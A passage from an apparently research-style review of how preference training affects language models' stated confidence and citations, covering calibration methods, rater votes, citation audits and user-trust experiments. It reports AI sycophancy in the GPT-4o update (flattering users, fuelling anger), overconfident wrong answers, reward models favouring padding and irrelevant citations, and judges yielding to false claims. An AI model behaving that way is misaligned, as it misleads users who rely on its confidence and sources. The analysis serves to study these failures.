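With the Brier term, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model can't increase it by deliberately giving a bad one. This isn't true of some other proper scoring rules. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier term, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.31, while a deliberate error with 0% confidence would get 0.

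Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack the information it needed. They rewarded the comparison model only for correctness. The last column averages results on six other question sets that neither model had trained on.

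| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 54% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 50% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 69% | 0.21 |

The correctness-only figures are what we would expect if the model claimed nearly 100% confidence in every answer. No rater judged its confidence during this training, so approval isn't the only cause of overconfidence. Rewarding only correctness gives a lucky guess full reward and doesn't penalize the model for claiming to be sure.

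RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task and lowered accuracy by about one point. When the team trained on mathematics instead, the error was 0.26 with the correctness reward and 0.10 with RLCR, again with nearly the same accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the reward, since prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty only reduced its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar tasks, however, RLCR's error of 0.21 is still large enough to mislead someone who takes the model's stated confidence literally, and the team didn't test whether people made better decisions with it.

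The method may also be hard to reproduce. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on it by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning. But *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an attempt with a similar reward on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in which average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training steps, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little tuning, so this shows only that success isn't automatic. Confidence may have stayed high because the algorithm learns by comparing several responses to the same question, and if all of them claim about 92%, it has no lower number to reward. The same researchers reached a calibration error of 0.031 by imitation training instead, using estimates of correctness derived from the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes while processing text.

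### Training against a simulated listener

A calibrated percentage helps only if the model displays it, and ordinary chatbot answers rarely include one. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) therefore trained models on the impression the whole response makes. For each of 10,000 trivia questions, a "speaker" model wrote ten responses, and a "listener" model estimated the chance that it would accept each one. The team removed the answer from the text so that the listener's estimate would depend on how confident the response sounded, not on whether the listener agreed with the answer.

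They then ranked the possible outcomes:

right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted.

DPO trained the speaker to favour responses with better outcomes. Like the decision objective in the theory section, the ranking of outcomes depends on the truth as well as the listener's reaction, so a persuasive wrong answer ranks worst instead of best. The ranking also assumes that accepting an error is worse than rejecting a correct answer.

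With Mistral-7B as the speaker, the listener's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones rose from 54% to 74%. Training on correctness alone raised it only to 58%. Calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.12. The model also declined to answer 25% of the time, up from less than 1%. When it did answer, its accuracy was generally similar to before. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the share of truthful responses rose from 27% to 55%, while informative ones fell from 99% to 90%.

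Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested human readers, but only five. The readers accepted or rejected answers to trivia questions, and the team discarded cases where a reader already knew the answer.

| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 of 37 (84%) | 32 of 42 (76%) | 8 points |
| After training | 30 of 37 (81%) | 17 of 41 (41%) | 40 points |

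This is one of the few direct demonstrations that training can lower the false-acceptance rate without making readers reject many more right answers. The cause of the drop is less certain. If the trained model declined questions as often in this test as in the automatic one, about 20 of its 78 responses gave readers no answer to accept. That alone could account for the 15 fewer false acceptances, and readers might have been no better at spotting the wrong answers that remained. Replacing a wrong guess with "I don't know" still protects readers, but it requires less skill with tone than the team suggests.

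The training also changed the model's tone. The model hedged more when it was wrong and added more detail when it was right, sometimes rudely. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it claimed 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people might not want to work with such a system. If developers later trained the model on ordinary ratings, raters who disliked its tone or hedging could undo some of the benefit.

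### Which kind of confidence each method corrects

In the RLCR experiments, Damani and colleagues examined the model trained only on correctness. The probability it assigned to the words of its answer ranked right answers above wrong ones 72% of the time, but its stated confidence did no better than chance. The model had useful information about its errors that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

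The internal probabilities weren't reliable as numbers, though, with a calibration error of 0.36. A reasoning model has usually reached its answer in the reasoning trace before it writes the final response, so it gives the words of that answer a very high probability. Showing users the internal probability would therefore not be enough without a further correction.

| Method | Internal probability | Stated number | Assertiveness of prose |
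|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-M and PPO-C | Not a target | Moves it towards the reward model's opinion of the answer | Not a target |
| RLCR | Not a target | Matches it to correctness | Not a target |
| Imitation of hidden-state estimates | Not a target | Matches it to an estimate from the model's internal state | Not a target |
| LACIE | Not a target | Changes it as one cue among several | Makes it reflect correctness, as judged by a simulated listener |

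A company could use RLCR and still have a chatbot that states its errors confidently, because the reward scores only the numerical confidence, not the wording. A user who didn't ask for a percentage might notice no improvement. LACIE does target the wording, but it relies on one simulated listener, so people who interpret hedges differently from that listener may not benefit.

### How well calibrated the models of 2026 are

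Zhou, Leng and Stengel-Eskin and their colleagues tested models that are now two or more generations old. Recent results are sometimes better, but they vary widely between models and tasks.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the 15 did worse than the 0.1875 that a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25%. Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question, so current models don't all err towards overconfidence.

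A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, and the volunteer was right on 70.5% of questions, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone with the volunteer's accuracy who stated 70.5% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer halved that score by knowing which answers were doubtful. Gemini would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% for every answer, and its actual score was only about 28% lower. On this evidence, from a single person, the best models are still worse at identifying their own errors than their scores suggest.

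Results are less favourable on tasks that resemble professional work. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested leading models on charts and financial documents. On the simple chart questions, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98% and was right 97% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was equally accurate but averaged only 89% confidence, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 98% confidence and was right 84% of the time.

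GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell to 83% on harder questions about a folder of documents, and to 79% when the folder also contained irrelevant files. Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. A model that always claims about 98% confidence will look well calibrated on easy questions but overconfident on hard ones. Sánchez, who works for a company called Toryx, warns that several of his conclusions depend on the automatic grader he used, so small differences between models may not mean much.

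The largest gap between stated confidence and accuracy comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Across 87 suitable problems, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Stating 50% every time would have given it a better Brier score. Its estimates still carried some information, since it solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70.

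The model probably looked more overconfident than it was because it chose the problems by its own estimates of success. Choosing this way tends to select tasks whose chances of success were overestimated, even if the estimates are right on average across all tasks. The model also made its estimates before trying the problems, whereas a chatbot user needs to know how likely a finished answer is to be right.

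None of these studies compared a model before and after preference training, so they can't show how much of the remaining miscalibration comes from that training. Developers have the earlier versions and could make that comparison, as OpenAI did in its technical report on GPT-4. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports for nine more recent releases or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They call their review illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

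## Evidence from deployed systems and records of user preferences

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the readers and usually the questions. People who use AI systems for their own purposes leave a different kind of evidence, such as votes between two answers or a thumbs up on a single answer. Developers also train models on these records. Wen and colleagues, for example, trained one of their reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena. If voters favour answers with many citations, a model trained on their votes may learn to add citations whether or not they support its claims.

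### Votes on answers with citations

In March 2025, Chatbot Arena added a section for models that search the web. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the section's first seven weeks. Users asked whatever they liked and saw answers from two unnamed models side by side, with clickable citations. They could vote for either answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". In that time, 11,650 users from 136 countries held about 24,000 conversations and cast 12,652 votes. They asked for a simple fact in only about a fifth of their questions. In the rest, they asked for things like analysis, recommendations or advice.

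To see what predicted the votes, the team used the same formula that reward models use. It gives each model a strength, and the team added a term for a feature of the answers:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + β × (normalised difference in the feature).

People tended to choose longer answers (β = 0.33) and answers with more citations (β = 0.21).

The team then checked whether the citations supported the text. For about 780 conversations, they collected the cited web pages and had Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims paired with their citations, then label each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of the labels. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant ones 0.27. With either coefficient, a one-unit advantage raises an answer's chance of winning from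 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, but they describe their analysis as purely correlational. At least three processes could produce the same votes. Citations might make an answer look credible whatever they link to. Models that search more thoroughly might write better answers and also cite more pages, some of them irrelevant. One Perplexity model won 63.9% of its contests when it retrieved more material from the web, compared with 57.6% at the ordinary setting. Voters might also like long answers, which have room for more citations of every kind. The team doesn't report controlling for length in the regression on supporting and irrelevant citations.

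The two coefficients are also less comparable than they look, because the team normalised each count, so one unit may represent a different number of supporting citations than irrelevant ones. When the researchers inspected the citations counted as "irrelevant", they found sources that were loosely related to the claim, and claims that differed subtly from what the source said. A reader would have to open the page and read it carefully to notice such problems.

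A vote also doesn't show whether the voter believed the answer. Someone can prefer the better-referenced of two answers and still doubt both, and most of these questions had no single right answer to check a vote against. The votes therefore can't be converted into a false-acceptance rate. They do show what a reward model would learn from them, and for that purpose the cause of the preference matters less. If irrelevant citations tend to appear in winning answers, a reward model that can't check sources is unlikely to learn to score them lower.

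### Researchers who preferred fewer citations

Researchers judging scientific answers voted differently. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, searched for public datasets in which people had compared answers with citations, but only two met their requirements. The larger comes from *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a site modelled on Chatbot Arena. Users ask a question about scientific literature, the site retrieves relevant passages from papers, and two models write answers from the same passages. Hou and colleagues used 12,249 of these comparisons, made by 102 researchers. The other dataset, ResearchQA, supplied 169 comparisons by 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise.

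The analysis separated the number of citations from their diversity. Diversity is the entropy of the citations,

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites five papers once each has the same diversity as one that cites the same five papers four times each, but the second has four times as many citations. The team also controlled for the length of each answer and for how much of its content the other answer lacked.

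In SciArena, an answer's chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points for each standard deviation of advantage in diversity and fell by 3.5 points for each standard deviation of advantage in the number of citations. In ResearchQA, it rose by 11.7 points for diversity and fell by 6.5 points for the number of citations. The effects of diversity in SciArena (p = 0.043) and of the number of citations in ResearchQA (p = 0.048) were barely significant.

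ResearchQA answers had numbered citations and a reference list, but sometimes a number in the text had no entry in the list, or an entry in the list was never cited. Each additional standard deviation of these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points.

The disagreement with Search Arena over the number of citations is smaller than it first appears. When diversity is held constant, a higher count largely means citing the same sources again, which the researchers may have found tiresome. But citing an additional source usually increases both diversity and the count. Adding the two effects gives a rough estimate that an answer one standard deviation ahead on both would have a chance of winning about 1.8 points lower in SciArena and 5.2 points higher in ResearchQA. The researchers therefore did not consistently dislike answers that drew on more sources.

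Several other differences could account for what remains.

| | Search Arena | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Anyone who visited the site | 102 researchers | 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise |
| Questions | Anything, often advice or analysis | Scientific literature | Scientific literature |
| Source material | Each model ran its own search | Both models had the same passages | Two fixed models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
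| Length held constant | Not reported for supporting and irrelevant citations | Yes | Yes |

SciArena does the searching and gives both models the same passages, which may matter a great deal. A long list of citations there can't be a sign that one model searched more widely, as it can be in Search Arena. Expertise may also matter, but no one has asked the public and researchers to judge the same answers, so the records can't be used to separate the effect of the judge from that of the task.

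Neither of the researchers' datasets contradicts the more worrying result from Search Arena, because Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether a source supported the claim attached to it. A reader can see on the page that a reference list is missing an entry, but has to open the source to find that it doesn't support a claim. The researchers could have opened the sources, but the analysis doesn't show whether they penalised citations that didn't support the claims.

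### Language models as judges of citations

Developers often replace human raters with language models, so Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four open models. Only Skywork was trained specifically to judge answers, and none could read the cited sources. The table shows how each standard deviation of advantage changed an answer's chance of winning in SciArena, in percentage points. Effects marked "n.s." weren't statistically significant.

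| Judge | Citation diversity | Number of citations | Length | Content the other answer lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2 (n.s.) | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 | +5.2 | +1.4 (n.s.) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 | +6.2 | −0.4 (n.s.) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 (n.s.) | +9.2 |

On SciArena's questions, all four models favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did. Llama, Gemma and Qwen also favoured long answers, which the researchers did not, so a developer who replaced the researchers with one of these models would add a reward for length. In ResearchQA, the human judges favoured longer answers more strongly than any of the models did. They also penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list. None of the models did so significantly, although they could have found the mismatches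 without opening a source, so replacing the human judges with a model would remove that penalty.

When Hou and colleagues changed the publication years in the reference lists or scrambled the words in the titles, the models were 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose the damaged answer. When they kept the titles but swapped the links, so that each title could lead to the wrong paper, the drop was only 2.0 to 4.0 points and was significant for only two of the four models. For a reader who wants to check a claim, a wrong link is probably a bigger obstacle than a wrong year. Publication dates in the future also had less effect on the models' choices than wrong dates in the past, which suggests that the models weren't really checking whether the references were valid.

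Stronger automatic judges may do better, but they still disagree with people fairly often. Zhao and colleagues found that the best one they tested, OpenAI's o3, matched researchers' votes 65.1% of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

### How often deployed citations support their claims

If voters and automatic judges rarely catch unsupported citations, it matters how common those citations are. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited public search systems, including those from OpenAI, Perplexity, You.com and Microsoft, along with "deep research" versions that spend longer and write full reports. The researchers collected answers through each product's website, split them into statements and downloaded the listed sources. They recorded which sources each statement cited, and GPT-5 judged which sources supported it.

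Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. The share of statements with no support in any listed source was 74.6% for You.com's deep research product and 97.5% for Perplexity's. Some systems also listed many links that they never cited, which can make an answer look better researched than it is.

The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with the accuracy range, because a statement that no source supports can't have an accurate citation. If at least 40% of Perplexity's citations were accurate, the accurate ones must all have been attached to the 2.5% of statements that had support. That could happen if most statements had no citation, but the two measures may also have treated the text differently, or the judge may have been too strict.

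The judge was only moderately reliable. Its verdicts on 100 cases had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human annotators. If the judge and the annotators had each marked half of the cases as supported, they would have agreed on 81% of them. Errors at this rate could shift any one system's score considerably, though they are unlikely to account for all of the inaccurate citations. The audit also left out the roughly 15% of links that the software couldn't open. One of the researchers works at Microsoft, whose Copilot was among the systems tested, though Copilot did poorly. Its deep research version gave one-sided answers to 94.8% of debate questions.

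These products change quickly, so rates from September 2025 may not describe current versions. More recent audits have also examined which sources AI search engines choose, rather than whether those sources support the claims. According to *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 real queries to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found that the systems cited some domains repeatedly and many others hardly at all. The same paper describes work by Strauss and colleagues (2025) that distinguishes the pages a system apparently visited from the pages it cited. A list of citations is therefore an incomplete record of the pages a system used, and a cited page can support a claim even if the system did not get the claim from it.

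None of these audits shows that training for approval caused the bad citations. A model can misread a page or attach the wrong link without being rewarded for it. Researchers would need to run the same audit on a model before and after preference training to settle the question.

### Raters who defend choices they didn't make

It is also unclear how stable the preferences in the vote records are. In Search Arena, three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, looked for a deeper kind of unreliability, choice blindness. In the original experiments, psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred it.

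Wu recruited 50 people online to compare pairs of AI responses from a dataset Anthropic published for preference training. Each person judged 20 pairs and explained some of their choices on a separate page, which showed only the response they had picked. On four of those pages, Wu showed the response they had rejected instead. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 substitutions, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

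One question asked why Lucifer is called the "morning star". A participant chose a response about the planet Venus. When the participant then saw the rejected response, which called Lucifer itself a planet, they praised it for "specific and accurate information".

The 91% makes that example look more typical than it is. Language models sorted the written reasons by which response they matched, and Wu checked the results.

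| Reason given after a substitution | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Said that this wasn't the response they had chosen | 9.0% |
| Matched the response they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Matched the substituted response | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people gave reasons that fitted their real choice. They may have remembered that choice and not looked closely at the new page, or noticed the change and not mentioned it. Only about a fifth of the reasons clearly defended the response the person had rejected.

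The experiment doesn't show that the votes are unstable, either. Participants made each choice before the substitution, so a normal system would have recorded it correctly. To measure stability, researchers would need to show people the same pair again later and see whether they chose the same response, which Wu leaves to future work. The finding bears more directly on raters' written explanations, which may be plausible but have little to do with why they voted as they did. Such explanations are therefore a poor way for developers to check whether a vote was careful.

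Participants in the same study agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above chance. This simpler figure is better evidence of a weak signal.

To see how much bad labels matter, Wu trained small reward models after swapping some of the labels at random. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were wrong for one model and 33% for the other. Accuracy on correctly labelled pairs fell much less, by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

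Given enough data, random labelling errors should shrink the gap between two responses' scores without changing which scores higher, though Wu treats the smaller gap as hidden damage. Suppose raters prefer one response 80% of the time, and a fifth of the labels are then reversed at random. The recorded preference falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The gap in scores, usually calculated as the log-odds of the preference, shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but the same response still scores higher.

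Systematic errors in preference labels are more dangerous than random ones, because more data only makes the reward model learn them better. An example would be raters favoring explanations with citations, regardless of what the citations say. Even random errors may have a similar effect when data are limited. In one of Wu's reward models, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were wrong. As the labels became less informative about quality, the model's scores depended more on length, and it would have given more reward to a padded explanation.

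Replacing people with language models didn't solve the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false statement in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu described the choice correctly but said that the other response was much better, the typical model agreed in 91% of cases. An automatic judge that isn't shown anyone's opinion wouldn't face that pressure, but one that discusses its verdicts with a user might.

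### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of user feedback changing a widely used model is an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

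In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, OpenAI said the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. This and other changes had each looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

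Users' ratings can be a useful training signal and still lead to flattery if they are given enough weight. Suppose a candid response scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 2 points lower on users' ratings. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid response scores higher overall by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering response scores higher by 0.2. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't said how much weight it gave to the ratings.

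OpenAI's tests before release also relied partly on user approval. Users in a small trial liked the new version, and most automatic tests looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

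OpenAI's account of the update, its own early assessment, is strong evidence that approval can mislead a developer in practice, but it provides little evidence about explanations. OpenAI doesn't discuss whether the update changed the model's reasons, citations or stated confidence, and it gives no figures for accuracy or for how often users accepted wrong answers. It also hasn't published a comparison in which only the thumbs-up reward was removed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change that reward caused.

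Even complete records of users' ratings wouldn't fill this gap, because each rating covers the whole response. OpenAI could learn more by asking both versions of the model the same questions with known answers and measuring how often people accept each version's wrong answers.

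## Tests of citations and quotations that readers can check

Readers can compare a citation with a source the model didn't write, so citations should be harder to fake than other explanations. But Search Arena's voters favoured irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. Their votes don't show whether they believed the answers. To find that out, researchers need to use questions with known answers and vary whether people see sources.

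### Sources beside right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Participants looked for sources and became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself, so the team studied sources and contradictions in a larger experiment.

In that experiment, 308 American adults answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", an invented AI system. The questions came from children's books of surprising facts, and fewer than half of a pilot group had answered each correctly. For every question, ChatGPT wrote one explanation for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. The team added three links from Perplexity, a search engine built on language models. Each participant saw all eight combinations of right or wrong answer, with or without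 an explanation, and with or without sources. They could open the links, but the team asked them not to search the web.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points | 52.6% |
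| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points | 51.5% |

Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because the team chose questions whose wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones. Explanations alone raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources alone lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points. The difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.002), but the team doesn't report the 6.2-point rise itself as significant.

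Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the most practical comparison is between explanations with and without sources. Here, adding sources raised acceptance of right answers by 1.7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 5.9, but people still accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong answers. When people saw sources without an explanation, they accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. By these figures, showing both leads to more correct decisions than showing sources alone if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time.

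Visible contradictions also helped participants reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002). The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves. Training may also remove this protection, since preference training made arguments for wrong answers more consistent in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

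Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well Theta had justified each answer. Across right and wrong answers, the average rating was 5.5 for explanations alone and 4.2 for sources alone, although people made more correct decisions with sources. Showing both got the highest average rating, 5.7.

Participants opened a source for about 26% of the answers that had any. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, and 45 opened one all four times. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who saw sources but didn't open them and 19.5% when there were none. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so these figures don't measure the effect of opening one. Opening a source didn't guarantee a correct answer, since people who did were still wrong 63% of the time. All the sources were real and relevant, but a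 relevant page doesn't necessarily answer the question.

### Random and broken links

Two other experiments tested citations that didn't support the answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which had zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. Some participants got links that a Google search had found for the answer, while others got links from earlier participants' questions.

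Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for demographic differences, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. The paper's abstract says that even random citations increased trust, but the paper doesn't report a test of the 0.13-point increase. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so random citations may have had no effect.

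The gap in trust between answers with relevant and random citations is puzzling because the citations looked identical until someone moved the mouse over them, which participants did for only 9.8% of answers. If checking caused the whole gap, each check would have had to lower trust by almost three points, but trust still averaged 7.55 for answers whose random citations people had checked. Some of the gap is probably due to chance differences between the groups. People trusted answers less when they had checked the citations, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

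*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 4,927 American adults. Participants rated answers that Google's AI Overviews had given to nine questions, mostly about public policy. The trust score was the average of five ratings, such as accuracy and completeness, on a seven-point scale. Adding references raised the score by 0.091 points, a small but statistically clear effect.

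Li and Aral also compared valid references with invalid ones and found no significant difference (−0.021 points, standard error 0.014). They conclude that references increase trust even when the links are broken or hallucinated. But each "invalid" answer had only one bad link, which was broken in five questions and led to an irrelevant page in two. The experiment shows that people rarely notice one bad reference among good ones, but not how they would react if every reference were bad.

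These results can be reconciled with the Theta experiment because people's trust can rise even as they accept fewer wrong answers. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, but fewer of them accepted Theta's answer. If Kim and colleagues had measured only confidence, sources would have seemed to make people less critical. Ding and colleagues measured trust, as did Li and Aral, but neither team recorded how often people accepted wrong answers.

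### How often people open a source

Outside experiments, people seem to open sources much less often. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked a link in Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same figures and finds that people were still less likely to click when a summary appeared, even after it adjusts for the type of query.

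The 1% figure could be somewhat too low, because Pew recorded at most three sources per summary and reran the searches in April to see what the summaries contained, when some could have changed. But the true figure would have to be many times higher to match the experiments. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found rates between Pew's and those in the experiments when it tested several chatbots with users. User satisfaction was high, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

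| Setting | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, thinking aloud | Opening a source | 64% |
| Kim and colleagues, main experiment | Opening at least one of three sources | 26% of answers |
| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, ChatGPT | Opening a source | About 12% |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation to see its address | 10% of answers |
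| Pew Research Center | Opening a source in a Google AI summary | 1% of page visits |

People can reasonably leave a source unopened, since many searches are for trivial facts. The high rate of opening sources among people thinking aloud suggests that being watched makes people more diligent. But citations can expose few errors if hardly anyone opens them, regardless of how they affect trust.

Chatbots could make citations easier to check by showing excerpts from the cited page beside the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes interviews in which participants saw mock-ups of this design. Readers could check a claim without leaving the conversation, but they would still depend on the system to choose the excerpt, and a misleading excerpt might convince them more than a link they never opened.

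### What a good citation requires

A citation can fail in at least five ways, and software catches some of them much more reliably than others.

| Requirement | What software can do | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Open the link or look up the reference | Whether a page that has moved or changed still counts as the same source |
| The quotation is exact | Search the source for the same words | Whether leaving words out has changed the meaning |
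| The passage supports the claim | Estimate this with a language model, with some errors | Close cases, such as a claim slightly broader than the passage |
| The passage is representative | Show the surrounding text and search for contrary evidence | Whether what the citation leaves out would change the conclusion |
| The source is reliable | Identify the publisher and look for retractions | Whether to believe this source on this question |

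A real quotation can mislead when it is taken out of context. Suppose a medical paper says, "Patients who took the drug recovered two days sooner. The difference disappeared once we accounted for their age." A chatbot claims that the drug speeds recovery and quotes only the first sentence. The citation passes the first three tests because the paper exists, the quotation is exact and the quoted sentence supports the claim. But the paper as a whole doesn't support it. A reader who finds the quoted words in the paper and stops there may become more convinced of the claim.

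Showing the next sentence would solve the problem in this example, but it wouldn't help if the age adjustment were in an appendix, or if five larger trials had found no benefit. To judge whether a passage is representative, a checker has to know what else the source says, and often what other sources say. Software can look for contrary passages, but someone still has to decide whether they matter.

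Real systems also fail the simpler test of whether a cited source supports the claim. One Google answer that Li and Aral collected for their experiment listed higher spending and lower taxes as ways governments fight inflation. Those are remedies for deflation, and the article it cited was called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". A program that checked only whether the link worked, or whether the article mentioned those policies, would have passed the citation. Language models can compare a claim with a passage, but in the DeepTRACE audit of search systems, GPT-5's judgments of support agreed only moderately with people's.

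Readers also see only some of what a system found. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages that its searches returned in one large dataset, and the rates for other chatbots ranged from 1.8% for Grok to 34.1% for DeepSeek. A chatbot with a low rate could cite the pages that agree with its answer and omit the rest, much as Milgrom's salesman presents only his most favourable facts. However, a low rate isn't a sign of bias, since many search results are irrelevant.

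Reliability is a separate problem, because a source can fully support a false claim. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) collected 396,188 citations and found that 64% of ChatGPT's citations were to brands' own websites, compared with 17% of Gemini's. A manufacturer's website is a good source for how much its vacuum cleaner weighs, but not for whether that vacuum cleaner is the best on the market. A blanket rule against company websites would lose useful information, while a system that checked only whether the source supports the claim would accept a company's praise of its own product.

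Showing readers the results of software checks can lower their trust. Li and Aral showed one group of participants answers with coloured highlights. Participants learned that green meant Google had found content likely to be similar to the statement, and orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant. The highlights lowered trust by 0.157 points on average, whereas references had raised it.

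### Citations as a training target

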